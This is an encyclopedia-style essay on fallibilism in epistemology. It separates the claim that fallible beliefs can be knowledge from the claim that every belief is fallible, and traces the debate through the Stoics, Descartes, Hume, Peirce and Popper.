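# Fallibilism: "a fallible claim can be true" and "all claims are fallible"

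## What the two claims say and how they are related

Fallibilism is a family of views in epistemology, the study of knowledge and the grounds for belief. All its versions hold that a person's grounds for a belief can be good and still leave open the possibility that the belief is mistaken. The word comes from the nineteenth-century American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, though the idea is much older. It now covers two claims. The first is that a belief can be true, and can even be knowledge, without a guarantee that it is true. The second is that no belief has such a guarantee. A philosopher can accept either claim and reject the other.

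Mira wants to take a train to Leeds on Saturday morning. The printed timetable at her station lists a departure at 10:42, so she believes that her train leaves then. Her belief is true if the train does leave at 10:42, whether or not anyone can show that it does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* gives the example of a coin that someone flips and never looks at. It may be true that the coin landed heads, even if nobody can tell.

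Mira also has a justification, which is what makes a belief reasonable to hold. Some philosophers think justification consists in the evidence a person has, here the printed sheet. Others think it consists in the reliability of the way she formed the belief, whether or not she can describe it. On either account, Mira's belief is better justified than that of a man on the platform who guesses 10:42. If the train leaves at 10:42, his belief is also true, but it was a lucky guess, whereas most people would say that Mira knew. Knowledge therefore requires at least belief, truth and justification. Most epistemologists think that each of these conditions is necessary, but few now think that the three together are enough.

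A belief is fallible when its justification does not rule out that it is mistaken. The sheet on the wall might be last winter's, or the railway might have changed the time overnight. Mira would then have read the same row and formed the same belief, but the belief would have been false. In *Fallibilism* (2010), Adam Leite says that the person could have had exactly the same justification even if the belief were false. In other words, the evidence for a fallible belief does not entail it. Evidence entails a claim when the claim must be true if the evidence is, and "the sheet lists 10:42" does not entail "the train leaves at 10:42".

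An infallible belief, by contrast, is held in such a way that it could not be mistaken. Tim Kraft, in *Scepticism, Infallibilism, Fallibilism* (2012), tests for this by considering all of Mira's possible doppelgängers, who are in exactly the same brain state as Mira but perhaps in different surroundings. Her belief is infallible only if the corresponding belief of every doppelgänger is true. Some of them are looking at out-of-date timetables, so her belief about the train fails. Her belief that she exists seems to pass, since any doppelgänger who believes that of herself is right. The test is severe because Kraft counts doppelgängers in every possible situation, however remote.

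Mira's claim would still be fallible if she strengthened her evidence to "The sheet is accurate and lists 10:42." That evidence entails that the train leaves at 10:42, but her grounds for thinking the sheet accurate leave room for error, so she could still be wrong about the train. Stephen Hetherington's *Fallibilism*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives a similar case. A man believes that he is a living, breathing Superman and infers that he is alive. The inference is valid, but his grounds for thinking that he is Superman are flawed.

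Feeling sure of a belief does not make it infallible either. In *Certainty*, Andrew Moon distinguishes psychological certainty, an extremely high degree of confidence, from epistemic certainty, a high degree of justification. His character Fred is certain that all vaccines are dangerous but has no good evidence for it. Mira may likewise feel no doubt about 10:42, but her belief is just as fallible. Nor does doubting a claim show that it is fallible. Someone may refuse out of obstinacy to accept a conclusive proof, but their doubt is not evidence of a flaw in the proof.

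### Three things fallibility is not

Hetherington sets aside three ideas that people easily mistake for the fallibility of a belief. The first is the fallibility of a person. A fallible person sometimes forms false beliefs but might believe infallibly on other occasions. Hetherington lists seven sources of mistakes, including poor senses, bad memory, fallacious reasoning and prejudice, and several of them could mislead someone reading a timetable. But a list of ways in which people go wrong does not show that every belief is open to error. Hetherington thinks that observation and research may be unable to settle that question conclusively, since researchers have the same weaknesses.

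A fallible belief need not be false, since the ending "-ible" marks only a possibility. Hetherington complains that commentators on science sometimes argue that scientific theories are "only theories", hence fallible, hence false. Nicholas Rescher, in *Fallibilism* (1998), also guards against this inference by describing scientific claims as tentative estimates. He expects many accepted beliefs in theoretical physics to turn out false, but this is a forecast about physics and does not follow from the meaning of "fallible".

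Contingency is harder to distinguish from fallibility, because the phrase "could have been false" fits both. A contingent truth is one that could have been otherwise. Hetherington's example is that at least a thousand kangaroos are alive in Australia, which is contingent because evolution might have taken another course. Contingency is a feature of the truth itself, whereas fallibility is a feature of someone's belief in it. Mira's existence is contingent, since her parents might never have met, yet she cannot believe falsely that she exists. A necessary truth, such as 2 + 2 = 4, could not have been false, but a child may accept it on the word of a teacher who gets most other sums wrong. Philosophers of logic and mathematics have had to face the difficulty this raises for the definition of fallibility, which is how to call the child's belief fallible when it cannot be false.

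### Three claims of different weight

With the terms fixed, it is possible to state three claims:

(1) A fallible belief can be true.

(2) A fallible belief can be knowledge.

(3) Every belief is fallible.

Claim (2) is fallibilism about knowledge, and claim (3) is universal fallibilism. Claim (1) has no name. It only rules out inferring "Mira is wrong" from "Mira might be wrong".

A fallible claim can be true. Suppose Mira believes that her train leaves at 10:42, and Tom, who has seen a notice about engineering work, believes that it does not. Tom's notice may refer to a different Saturday, so his belief is as fallible as Mira's. But the train either leaves at 10:42 or it doesn't, so one of these fallible beliefs is true. A sceptic, who holds that we know nothing or almost nothing, can accept this argument. The sceptic objects that Mira does not know when her train leaves, and she may lack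 that knowledge even if she has the time right.

Fallibilism about knowledge goes much further. It implies that Mira can know that her train leaves at 10:42, even though she would have had the same grounds on a morning when the sheet was wrong. Infallibilism, the opposing view, holds that knowledge requires grounds that exclude error. Leite rests the case for fallibilism mainly on ordinary practice. Most scientific knowledge, and much everyday knowledge, seems to come from evidence that does not entail what people conclude from it. He observes that people ordinarily know who is President, although their grounds usually don't entail that the President did not die in the past five minutes. An infallibilist has to say either that nobody knows such things or that people's grounds are better than they look.

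Claim (2), as it stands here, is about whether evidence and other grounds leave error possible, not whether knowledge does. *What Are We Doing When We Are Doing Epistemology?* discusses a recent exchange between Leite and his critic Jody Azzouni. Leite says that people can know things although their *evidence* is compatible with various possibilities of error, while Azzouni describes fallibilism as the view that a person's *knowledge* of something is compatible with the possibility that it is not so. A fallibilist of Leite's sort can accept the statement about evidence and reject the one about knowledge, since "possible" has several meanings and on one of them whatever a person knows to be false is no longer possible for that person.

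Fallibilism does not imply that anyone can know a falsehood. Knowledge is factive, meaning that whatever a person knows is true. If the train leaves at 10:47, Mira did not know that it leaves at 10:42, even if she was sensible to trust the sheet that said so. John Norton, in *Empiricism, Epistemology and the Gettier Problem* (2026), quotes the epistemologist Baron Reed's point that saying someone can know what *could have been* false is not the same as saying someone can know what *is* false. Not everyone accepts factivity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Allan Hazlett argued in 2010 that "knows" is not a factive verb, because people sometimes use it for false beliefs. For example, people might say that many "knew" before the 2016 American election that Hillary Clinton would win. Most epistemologists consider such uses exaggerations. That seems the better reading of this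 example at least, because the people who "knew" Clinton would win would hardly have insisted the morning after the election that they had known it.

Factivity also takes the sting out of a popular objection, "If you know, you can't be wrong." The slogan has more than one reading, and it helps to write two of them out, with K*p* for "she knows that *p*" and □ for "it must be the case that":

□(K*p* → *p*): it must be the case that, if she knows something, it is true.

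K*p* → □*p*: if she knows something, then that thing is a necessary truth.

The upper formula expresses factivity, which fallibilists accept. The lower one would limit knowledge to things like arithmetic, so Mira could not know a train time even if the driver told her. Most epistemologists think it is false. Leite adds a reading on which fallibilists and their opponents do disagree, namely that whenever a person knows something, something about her state of belief entails that it is true. But he says the slogan is then "hardly a truism". It simply states infallibilism, so it cannot serve as an argument for it.

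Some readers will still feel that a belief that could be mistaken shouldn't be called knowledge. Hetherington traces this feeling to a confusion between two questions. Suppose a student has good but fallible grounds for thinking she passed an exam, and asks herself whether she knows that she passed. She can work out at most that *if* she passed, she knows it. Her grounds are her only means of telling whether she passed, and they don't settle whether she did, so she will naturally hesitate to say she knows. The epistemologist asks whether a belief that is both true and fallibly justified is knowledge, and one can answer yes to that without seeing the exam results. Hetherington's diagnosis explains why fallible knowledge seems suspect to the believer, but it doesn't prove that such knowledge exists. An infallibilist can agree with him about the student and still answer no to the epistemologist's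 question.

### Four positions

Claim (2) implies claim (1) because only true beliefs can be knowledge, so a fallible belief that is knowledge is a true fallible belief. Claims (2) and (3) are logically independent, so someone can consistently accept both, either one alone, or neither. Each combination corresponds to a recognisable position.

| | A fallible belief can be knowledge | No fallible belief can be knowledge |
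|---|---|---|
| Every belief is fallible | The common view: people know a great deal, and none of it with a guarantee | Scepticism: nobody knows anything |
| Some beliefs are infallible | Fallible knowledge with exempt certainties: Mira knows her train time fallibly and her own existence infallibly | Descartes' ideal: knowledge excludes error, and some beliefs meet that standard |

Scepticism, the view that no belief is knowledge, follows from two premises. The first, infallibilism, is that knowledge requires conclusive justification. The second, universal fallibilism, is that no belief has conclusive justification. Universal fallibilism alone does not lead to scepticism, so a philosopher can say that every belief is fallible without giving up on knowledge. Philosophers who hold the common view do this by rejecting infallibilism. In the seventeenth century, René Descartes instead kept infallibilism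 and looked for beliefs that not even an all-powerful deceiver could make false.

Bernhard Salow (2026), in *Skepticism and Fallibilism*, a review of a book by Jonathan Kvanvig, notes that scepticism has few contemporary defenders. Philosophers mostly bring it up to find the flaw in an argument for it. Kelp, Carter and Simion (2022), in *How to be an infallibilist*, describe a new form of infallibilism on the rise, but report that most contemporary epistemologists think one can know something on evidence that does not entail it. This view places the majority in the left-hand column but leaves open which row they belong in.

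The row is harder to judge. Hetherington thinks most epistemologists accept the unrestricted version of fallibilism, but he also says they believe that knowledge "is rarely, if ever" based on infallible justification, and "rarely" and "never" belong in different rows of the table. Well-known candidates for exemption include propositions about one's own existence or current mental states, which Moon mentions as perhaps the only epistemic certainties left once a person has taken Descartes' deceiver seriously. Others might treat the senses as fallible but exempt some reasoning, for instance in mathematics. So a fair number of philosophers who call themselves fallibilists without further comment may well belong in the lower left cell. For most purposes they don't need to decide whether any claims are exempt, since whether Mira can know her train time does not depend on whether she can be mistaken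 about being in pain.

Kraft draws up a similar table but sorts views by whether they make infallibility a requirement for knowledge. A philosopher who drops that requirement isn't committed to saying that anyone knows anything, because knowledge might have some other requirement that nobody can meet. In the table above, a philosopher who thought so would be in the right-hand column with the infallibilists, but for a different reason. Kraft thinks it is possible to reach that position this way.

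"All knowledge is fallible" is a different thesis from claim (2), though the two are easy to confuse. It follows from universal fallibilism, given that anyone who knows something believes it. It is also trivially true if there is no knowledge, so a sceptic can accept it. The common view adds that some knowledge exists.

### Each belief, or all of them together

"Every belief could be false" can mean that each belief, taken individually, could be false, or that all beliefs could be false together. The second reading is more worrying, but it does not follow from the first. Suppose a detective has one statement from each of ten witnesses. She knows that exactly one witness lied and that the other nine statements are true, but she doesn't know who lied. Any one of the ten statements could be false, but they could not all be false, because nine are true. If she has no more reason to suspect one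 witness than another, she should give each statement a 90% chance of being true.

Kraft uses this difference to separate fallibilism from scepticism. He considers only empirical beliefs, those that depend on perceptual experience. The fallibilist holds that for each such belief there is a possible situation in which it is false. The sceptic, on a natural first reading, holds that there is one possible situation in which all of them are false. The sceptic's statement implies the fallibilist's, but not the reverse. Kraft credits the observation to Ludwig Wittgenstein, who remarked in *On Certainty* that one may be able to doubt any particular thing without being able to doubt everything at once, and to Donald Davidson, who drew the same distinction in 1983.

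The sceptic's statement in this form is false. Most people believe that there are animals and that there are no unicorns. Either belief could be false, but they can't both be, because if there were no animals, there would be no unicorns. Kraft points out that any reasonably large and consistent set of beliefs is likely to contain some that cannot be false together, so nobody can be wrong about everything.

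Kraft doesn't think this defeats the sceptic so quickly. A brain in a vat, which a computer feeds with experiences of a world that is not there, correctly believes that it has a brain. But its reasons come from simulated people with simulated anatomies and have nothing to do with the actual brain in the vat, so it is right by accident and does not know. According to Kraft, the sceptic should say that there is a possible situation in which none of a person's empirical beliefs is *knowledge*, whether or not some of them are true. He restates the fallibilist's claim to match, as the view that for each empirical belief there is some situation in which that belief is not knowledge.

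Ordinary grounds for doubt are local, in that each casts doubt on only a few beliefs and a person can use the rest to investigate it. The woman across the street might be Anne's unknown twin, or the timetable might be last winter's. Mira can ask at the ticket office whether the timetable is current. The detective can check one witness's story against the others because most of them told the truth. Fallibilists have often relied on this. They hold that any belief may be wrong, but that people can find their mistakes and correct them piece by piece.

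Kraft argues that this reliance creates a problem, because a brain in a vat also revises its beliefs carefully and constantly in the light of new experience, yet never gets any closer to knowing about the world outside. He concludes that a person has reason to expect correction to work only if she can first exclude such global possibilities. A sceptic can demand this without also asking her to exclude unknown twins and old timetables. Fallibilists can reply that correction works as long as people are not in fact brains in vats, whether or not they know that they aren't. Kraft considers this reply and resists it. Who is right depends on whether a method can yield knowledge simply because it works, or only if there is first a reason to trust it. Universal fallibilism does not decide that question, because it would be true even if nothing worse could ever happen to anyone than meeting one liar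 among ten witnesses.

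## Certainty as the standard, and Peirce's break with it (to 1914)

Philosophers defended infallibilism long before fallibilism had a name. In Athens in the third and second centuries BCE, the Stoics and the Academy argued about whether anybody knew anything, and both assumed that knowledge has to exclude error. Zeno of Citium founded the Stoic school. The Academy, which Plato had founded, turned sceptical when Arcesilaus took charge of it in about 273 BCE.

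### The Stoics and the Academic sceptics

For the Stoics, an impression was an image stamped on the mind, and to assent to an impression was to believe what it presents. They held that a person knows an ordinary fact, such as that the man in front of her is Socrates, when she assents to a "cognitive" impression. Such an impression comes from what is really there, matches it exactly, and is of a kind that could not have come from what is not there.

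According to Cicero, Zeno added the last condition because of a question from Arcesilaus (quoted in Dutant 2015, *The Legend of the Justified True Belief Analysis*). Zeno had at first required only an accurate impression of something real. Arcesilaus asked whether that was enough if a false impression could be just like the true one. Zeno saw that it wasn't, and strengthened the definition. Arcesilaus agreed with the change, and then put all his effort into showing that no impression meets the stronger definition.

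The Academics argued that for any true impression there could be a false one just like it, so nobody ever has a cognitive impression and nobody knows anything. They pointed out that a wax pomegranate can look exactly like a real one, and one egg or twin exactly like another, and they also cited dreams and madness. The Stoics still held that knowledge requires cognitive impressions, but insisted that these differ from all others, as horned snakes differ from other snakes, and that an attentive person can tell the difference, perhaps after some training. This committed them to saying that seeing Socrates gives an impression that seeing his twin could not give.

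Many epistemologists today find that incredible. So did Carneades, who led the Academy in the second century BCE and thought that false impressions could be just as vivid and obvious as true ones. But philosophers still found the Stoic view tempting in the twentieth century. G. E. Moore thought it very likely self-contradictory to suppose that he was dreaming while having all his present experiences and memories.

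The Stoics objected that nobody could live by the Academics' doctrine, since people have to act on something. Carneades answered, perhaps only for the sake of argument, that they can act on "convincing" impressions, which are clear, vivid and mostly true. He saw no reason to distrust the rest because a few turn out false. Philo of Larissa, a later head of the Academy, also let people form opinions on the basis of such impressions, provided they realised that these were only opinions. The Academy thus arrived at the idea of a reasonable but fallible belief, which it did not count as knowledge even when it was true.

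### Was certainty the traditional standard?

Dutant thinks that the two schools shared a view of knowledge, which he calls Classical Infallibilism, and that nearly all Western philosophers went on to hold it until about 1950. On this view, a person knows something when her belief has a "discernible mark of truth", a property that no false belief could have and that attention can reveal. More exactly, the property is discernible if a sufficiently attentive person believes that her belief has it when, and only when, it does. The same property must meet both conditions. Mira can tell that her belief is about a train, but false beliefs can be about trains too. Only true beliefs have the property of being true, but attention, however close, will not always reveal it.

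Textbooks usually give a different history, in which philosophers traditionally defined knowledge as justified true belief until Edmund Gettier produced counterexamples in 1963. Dutant agrees that Gettier refuted the definition but denies that it was traditional. The only philosophers people can cite for it from before the mid-twentieth century are Plato, Kant and Bertrand Russell. Roderick Chisholm, one of the philosophers Gettier criticised, proposed it as his own in the 1950s and began calling it "traditional" only in 1977. It would also be odd for philosophers to have held the definition for two thousand years without noticing such ordinary counterexamples. For example, a jury might acquit an innocent man because it had good reason to believe a false alibi. Dutant's explanation is that a philosopher who demanded a mark of truth would never have said that the jury knew he was innocent.

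In *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690), John Locke wrote that even the highest probability falls short of certainty, "without which there can be no true knowledge". He allowed that people know about their own ideas, the existence of God and the things they currently perceive, but treated nearly everything else as a matter of probability. On this view, Mira knows there is a sheet of paper in front of her but has only a probable opinion about Saturday's train. Lex Newman reads Locke as holding that knowledge is justified true belief, but the justification he finds in Locke guarantees truth, so Locke is an infallibilist on his reading too.

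The dispute about Immanuel Kant is more substantial. Kant defined knowledge as assent that is "both subjectively and objectively sufficient". Andrew Chignell takes objective sufficiency to be a high objective probability. A belief can meet that standard and still be false, so Chignell has to add a separate condition that the belief be true. He points to lectures in which Kant allows that grounds for the opposite may remain even when a person's grounds are objectively sufficient. Dutant replies that a falsehood can have some grounds without having sufficient ones. He also notes that Kant defined probability as assent on *insufficient* grounds and never states the extra condition Chignell needs. These points make the infallibilist reading plausible, but Dutant claims only that the question is open.

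Robert Pasnau's *Epistemology Idealized* offers a rival account of the whole period, in which philosophers were seldom interested in analysing knowledge and mainly wanted to describe the best cognitive state humans could hope for. If he is right, certainty was an ideal rather than a minimum, and a philosopher who prized it need not have denied that Mira knows her train time. Dutant accepts this for Aristotle's and Descartes' accounts of science. He objects that the Stoics and Academics were arguing about whether people know everyday things, such as which of two men is Socrates. Dutant seems right about this, and Pasnau's account fits them badly.

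Dutant admits that his picture is crude, and he lists exceptions. In the fourteenth century, John Buridan held that we can know things about nature from evidence that God could miraculously make misleading, though he may have meant only that the evidence guarantees truth as long as nature runs its course. Frank Ramsey, writing shortly before 1931, is a clear exception, because he counted beliefs as knowledge when they came from inductive methods that he admitted were merely reliable. Dutant makes a strong case that justified true belief was not the traditional definition of knowledge. It is harder to show that almost everyone required a discernible mark of truth, since few of these writers said so explicitly.

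### Descartes' deceiver

Descartes revived the Academics' challenge in a more extreme form. In the *Meditations on First Philosophy* (1641) he resolved to set aside every belief he could find a reason to doubt. His senses had sometimes deceived him about small or distant things. That gave him no reason to doubt that he was sitting by the fire, but he had dreamt of doing so while in bed. The possibility that he was dreaming still seemed to give him no reason to doubt arithmetic, since two and three make five whether he is awake or asleep. So he asked whether an all-powerful God might make him go wrong every time he added two and three, and then imagined, in place of God, a malicious demon bent on deceiving him about everything.

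One can set the argument out in steps:

(A) For any belief a person has, a sufficiently powerful deceiver could arrange for her to have the same grounds and be mistaken.

(B) If she could have the same grounds and be mistaken, her grounds do not rule out error.

(C) So every belief is fallible.

(D) Knowledge requires grounds that rule out error.

(E) So nobody knows anything.

Step (A) needs only the possibility of a deceiver, and nothing else in the argument requires one to exist or even to be likely. That possibility supports the argument only as far as (C), universal fallibilism. It doesn't support (D), infallibilism, so someone who thinks that Mira knows her train time can accept (C) without accepting (D).

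Step (A) is somewhat harder to defend for arithmetic. On most views, even a demon could not make two and three add up to anything but five. He could only make the person doing the sum reach a wrong answer while feeling just as sure that she was right. Whether her belief is fallible when he leaves her alone depends on how one defines fallibility for truths that could not have been false.

Descartes did not stop at (C) or accept (E). He thought he could prove that a non-deceiving God exists, and that whatever he perceived clearly and distinctly was therefore true. Dutant points out that Descartes distinguished two grades of knowledge. An atheist, Descartes wrote, can know clearly that the angles of a triangle equal two right angles, but this is not true *scientia*, or scientific knowledge, because someone could still make the atheist doubt it. Even the lower grade requires clear and distinct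 perception, and Descartes held that only truths can be perceived that way. So the atheist's knowledge of geometry is not fallible in the sense at issue here.

### The cogito and Lichtenberg's objection

Before he brought God into the argument, Descartes had found a belief for which step (A) fails. He wrote in the Second Meditation that however much the demon deceives him, it can never make him nothing while he thinks that he is something. "I am, I exist" is true whenever he thinks it. Philosophers call this the cogito, from the Latin version of "I think, therefore I am".

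The cogito is the first serious counterexample to universal fallibilism, because Descartes must exist to have the thought, even if the demon is deceiving him. But it covers very little, since he cannot learn from it whether he has a body or existed yesterday.

Georg Christoph Lichtenberg, an eighteenth-century physicist at Göttingen, thought that Descartes had still assumed too much. He wrote in his notebooks that one should say "it thinks", as one says "it is lightning". Saying "I think" already assumes an "I", and Lichtenberg held that we make this assumption out of practical need, not because we find an "I" in the thinking. If he is right, Descartes is entitled only to the belief that some thinking is going on.

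This does not rescue universal fallibilism, because nobody can be mistaken in believing that some thinking is going on, either. Anyone who believes it makes it true by doing so. Lichtenberg disputes only the content of the infallible belief. A defender of universal fallibilism could instead amend the definition of a fallible belief. On one version, described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a belief that cannot be false is still fallible if the believer reached it by a general way of thinking that can lead to false beliefs. Someone who believes that he exists because a fortune-teller told him so would then believe it fallibly. But Descartes reached the belief by noticing that he was thinking it, and it is not obvious that this method could lead to false beliefs.

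### Hume and the unobserved

In *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748), David Hume questioned inferences from experience without supposing that a demon deceives us. Bread has always nourished people, so they expect the next loaf to nourish them too. Their past experience does not entail that it will, because they can suppose without contradiction that the next loaf will poison them. The conclusion would follow if they knew that unobserved cases resemble observed ones. Hume argued that they cannot prove this by logic alone, since a change in the course of nature is conceivable, or learn it from experience, since every argument from experience already assumes it.

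Hume's remark about the next loaf is enough to show that such beliefs are fallible. His further conclusion, that no reasoning supports the step from observed to unobserved cases, is much more contentious. Someone can reject it and still agree that nobody has a guarantee about the next loaf.

The argument applies to Mira's belief about her train and to everything else that people infer about the future or about places they haven't seen. It doesn't apply to her belief that she exists, or to her belief that two and two make four, which she doesn't infer from observed cases. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore treats Hume's fallibilism as a seemingly narrower form. Hume had a separate argument about arithmetic, which doesn't depend on the problem of the unobserved. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), he observed that the rules of a demonstration may be certain, but the person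 who applies them can always make a mistake.

### What Peirce denied

Charles Sanders Peirce (1839–1914) was a logician and a working scientist. In an autobiographical note from the 1890s, quoted in a reader's letter in The Dish's *To Doubt With Conviction, Ctd* (2010), he recalled that he had for years collected his ideas under the name "fallibilism". He thought that nothing stops intellectual growth as surely as being cocksure, and that the first step towards finding something out is to admit that one does not yet satisfactorily know it. He said his philosophy grew out of "a contrite fallibilism, combined with a high faith in the reality of knowledge".

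His fullest statement is a lecture text of about 1897, *Fallibilism, Continuity, and Evolution*. There he denies that reasoning can ever give people absolute certainty, absolute exactitude or absolute universality. All reasoning about the world, he says, estimates the proportion of something in a whole collection from its proportion in a sample, and he derives each denial from that:

- *Certainty.* The rest of the collection may be utterly unlike the sample.
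- *Exactitude.* A sample is finite and can show only certain proportions. A sample of twenty, for instance, can show only twentieths, whereas the true figure might lie anywhere in between.
- *Universality.* Suppose someone established that the ratio of sinful people to all people was exactly one to one. Among infinitely many generations there could still be a thousand sinless people, because a finite number of exceptions would not alter the ratio.

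So far Peirce's argument covers roughly the same ground as Hume's. To reach a universal conclusion, Peirce also has to show that nothing other than reasoning could guarantee a claim, and he considers three candidates. The weakest is revelation. People can establish only by reasoning that a text is inspired, God might have had his own purposes in inspiring an error, and copyists make mistakes, as when one printed Bible left the "not" out of a commandment. The second candidate is truths that people supposedly know *a priori*, without relying on experience, such as the axioms of geometry. Peirce replies that supposedly innate truths have a poor historical record, and that taking their certainty for granted is "barring the gate of inquiry". He adds that the historical evidence is very strong but not infallible.

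The remaining candidate for certainty is direct experience. Even someone who is hallucinating cannot be wrong about how things appear to her. Peirce answers that an appearance is "neither certain nor uncertain, because it affirms nothing". As soon as she makes a judgement about it, the appearance is past and she has to rely on memory, which is fallible. This is a good reply to anyone who claims infallible knowledge of how things looked a moment ago. It does not refute the cogito, because "I exist" is a judgement that affirms something, and it is true whether or not the person making it remembers anything.

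### What he said about arithmetic

Peirce concludes that "we never can be absolutely sure of anything." Two pages later he imagines being asked whether it is then uncertain that twice two is four, and he seems to retreat. He says fallibilism holds only that people "cannot attain absolute certainty concerning questions of fact". He counts it as a question of fact whether a room has two people in it and whether each has two eyes. But he takes the claim that there are four eyes *if* there are two people with two eyes each to be about the number system, which human beings made up. Fallibilism "neither affirms nor denies" that people can have sure knowledge of the creations of their own minds.

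He then nearly takes even this back. He tells his audience that about one person in twenty can be hypnotised into accepting nonsense, and that for all they know he is a hypnotist who has made them believe that twice two is four. Peirce says that a very rich man ought not to stake his whole fortune against one cent on its truth, since he could not make very many millions of such bets before losing one. He estimates that no one should bet on any truth of science at odds of more than about a million million to one.

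He returned to the example in the first of his 1903 Lowell Lectures in Boston, transcribed on the manuscript site FromThePage. Anyone may make a mistake in addition, he argued, so it is barely possible that everyone who has ever added two and two has made the same one. In a "purely theoretical and artificial sense", then, the sum is not certain. But Peirce immediately asked what use there is in that sense of the word.

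Within a few years, Peirce left arithmetic out of fallibilism, brought it in, and then doubted whether including it mattered. *Charles S. Peirce's Universal Fallibilism* (2000) takes his fallibilism to cover every claim to truth, including those in mathematics. The examples of the hypnotist and the common slip support that reading, but it does not fit the sentence about questions of fact, where Peirce was explaining his own doctrine.

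In the continuation of the lecture, Peirce uses the laws of mechanics to answer people who grant all this but ask why so small a doubt should matter. Experiments have confirmed these laws very closely, but no experiment could show that they are perfectly exact. Particles might deviate from them by less than anyone can detect, so no one is entitled to assume that the universe is a machine. Peirce himself believed that nature contains real spontaneity, but he did not infer this from fallibilism, which only left the question open. The inference would have been a bad one, since a law that might be inexact may still be exact. He argued for spontaneity on the ground that exact laws could never have produced the variety of the world.

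### Beliefs that nobody doubts

Peirce thought that Descartes' programme of doubting everything was a sham. He argued in *The Fixation of Belief* (1877) that writing down a question does not start an inquiry: "There must be a real and living doubt." Real doubt comes from outside, usually as a surprise, and a person cannot produce it at will any more than she can surprise herself. Mira has a reason to doubt the timetable if she reaches the platform and finds it deserted, but not if she merely imagines a deceiving demon.

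It follows that anyone who inquires starts with many beliefs that she does not doubt. In 1905 Peirce wrote that a person must and does regard whatever she does not doubt as "infallible, absolute truth". Boyd, in *Levi's Challenge and Peirce's Theory/Practice Distinction*, pairs this remark, which sounds like the opposite of fallibilism, with Peirce's further view that the stock of undoubted beliefs changes. For example, people once could not help believing the biblical account of creation, but after Darwin many of them could doubt it.

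Isaac Levi argued in 1980 that Peirce could not have it every way. He found three commitments in Peirce's writings:

- Every belief is corrigible, that is, open to being given up later.
- For any matter of fact, a person should always treat its falsity as a serious possibility.
- What a person knows determines which possibilities are serious for her. It is logically possible that a tossed coin will fly off towards Alpha Centauri, but someone who knows about coins need not take that seriously.

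If knowing something rules out its falsity as a serious possibility, and the falsity of every matter of fact is always a serious possibility, then nobody knows any matter of fact. Only logic and mathematics can then be known. Levi took those to be permanently beyond revision, so the first commitment fails as well.

Levi suggested that Peirce kept two standards, one for science and one for practical life, and several passages support him. Peirce wrote that action requires belief without reservation, whereas a scientist must be ready to dump his whole "cart-load of beliefs" the moment experience goes against them. In 1898 he even said that science contains no beliefs, only propositions that nobody competent currently disputes. Elizabeth Cooke objects that this would make fallibilism pointless, because it would not apply in practical life, and in science it would apply only to hypotheses, which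 nobody thought infallible anyway. Boyd also rejects the double standard, and argues that theory and practice differ in fact but are subject to the same norms.

Cheryl Misak's solution is simpler. She distinguishes *indubitable* beliefs, which people do not in fact doubt, from *infallible* ones. This resembles the distinction between psychological and epistemic certainty. It fits most of what Peirce says, and even his awkward remark of 1905 is about what people *regard* as infallible. It also weakens Levi's second commitment. If Mira's grounds leave an error possible, it does not follow that she has to take that error seriously.

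### Did Peirce believe in fallible knowledge?

Peirce's remark that nobody can be absolutely sure of anything comes very close to universal fallibilism. His "high faith in the reality of knowledge" comes close to fallibilism about knowledge, if the knowledge he meant includes what fallible inquirers find out. He used one word for the whole outlook and did not say which claim it named. His arguments about samples, memory and hypnotists all support the universal claim. None of them shows that a person can know something without a guarantee, which he seems to have assumed.

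Dutant doubts that Peirce believed it. He classes Peirce, with Karl Popper, among the philosophers who allow reasonable opinion but deny knowledge, and he cites a passage in which Peirce mocks people who think that "science" means knowledge. The passage is weak evidence, because Peirce is complaining that such people learned about science from books, and arguing that science is the activity of finding things out and not a body of results. He could say that and still think that the activity yields knowledge. *The Moderate Fallibilism of Science*, a chapter on Peirce, finds in him an assurance that science converges on the truth, but this concerns where inquiry is heading and does not settle what anyone knows now.

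The most revealing text is Peirce's fourth Lowell Lecture, in FromThePage's transcription of the 1903 manuscript. Peirce asks how knowing something differs from having sufficient reason to be entirely confident of it. The only difference he can find is that a person will always have reason to be confident of what she knows, whereas new light may one day give her reason to deny something of which she is now rightly confident. On that account, two people could have equally good grounds today and only one of them could know, because of evidence that neither has yet seen. This comes very close to an account of fallible knowledge. But Peirce then wonders whether anyone truly has sufficient reason for entire confidence unless such new light is "manifestly impossible". This is the infallibilist's question, and he puts it aside without answering it.

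## Popper and the charge of self-refutation (1934 to 2022)

Karl Popper (1902–1994) built a philosophy of science on the idea Peirce had named. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he was briefly a Marxist in Vienna around 1919 but gave up Marxism because he found it doctrinaire. He also heard Albert Einstein lecture on relativity, and was struck by a critical spirit that he found wholly missing in Marx, Freud and Adler. In *Logik der Forschung* (1934) he argued that no number of observations can establish a scientific law, but a single counterexample can refute one. He concluded that scientists should propose bold conjectures and try hard to refute them.

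The observations that refute a law are also open to error, since a thermometer, for example, may be faulty. Popper compared science to a building on piles driven into a swamp. The builders stop driving the piles deeper when they are firm enough to carry the structure for the time being, even though they have not reached rock.

### Truth without a criterion

In 1962 Popper added an essay, "Facts, Standards, and Truth", to *The Open Society and Its Enemies*. In it he argued that one theory can be truer than another even though any theory may be wrong. According to *Facts, Standards and Truth* (2013), an online guide to the essay, it came out of intensive discussions with William Bartley, a younger philosopher, and Popper considered relativism the main philosophical malady of the time. By relativism he meant the view that the choice between competing theories is arbitrary.

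Popper thought that people slide into relativism because they demand a criterion of truth, a method for deciding whether any given claim is true. The Stoics believed that the cognitive impression gave them one. If people think the word "true" is empty without such a method, and then find that there isn't one, they will conclude that there is no truth to look for. Popper agreed that there is no general criterion but denied that "true" needs one to have a meaning. He pointed out that people know what they mean by "meat gone bad" even when they can't tell bad meat from good, and that a doctor knows what tuberculosis is without recognising every case. Likewise, it is true that Mira's train leaves at 10:42 if the train leaves at 10:42, whether or not anyone can find out. Popper took this account of truth from the logician Alfred Tarski, who had shown how to define truth for a formal language without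 providing a way to recognise it.

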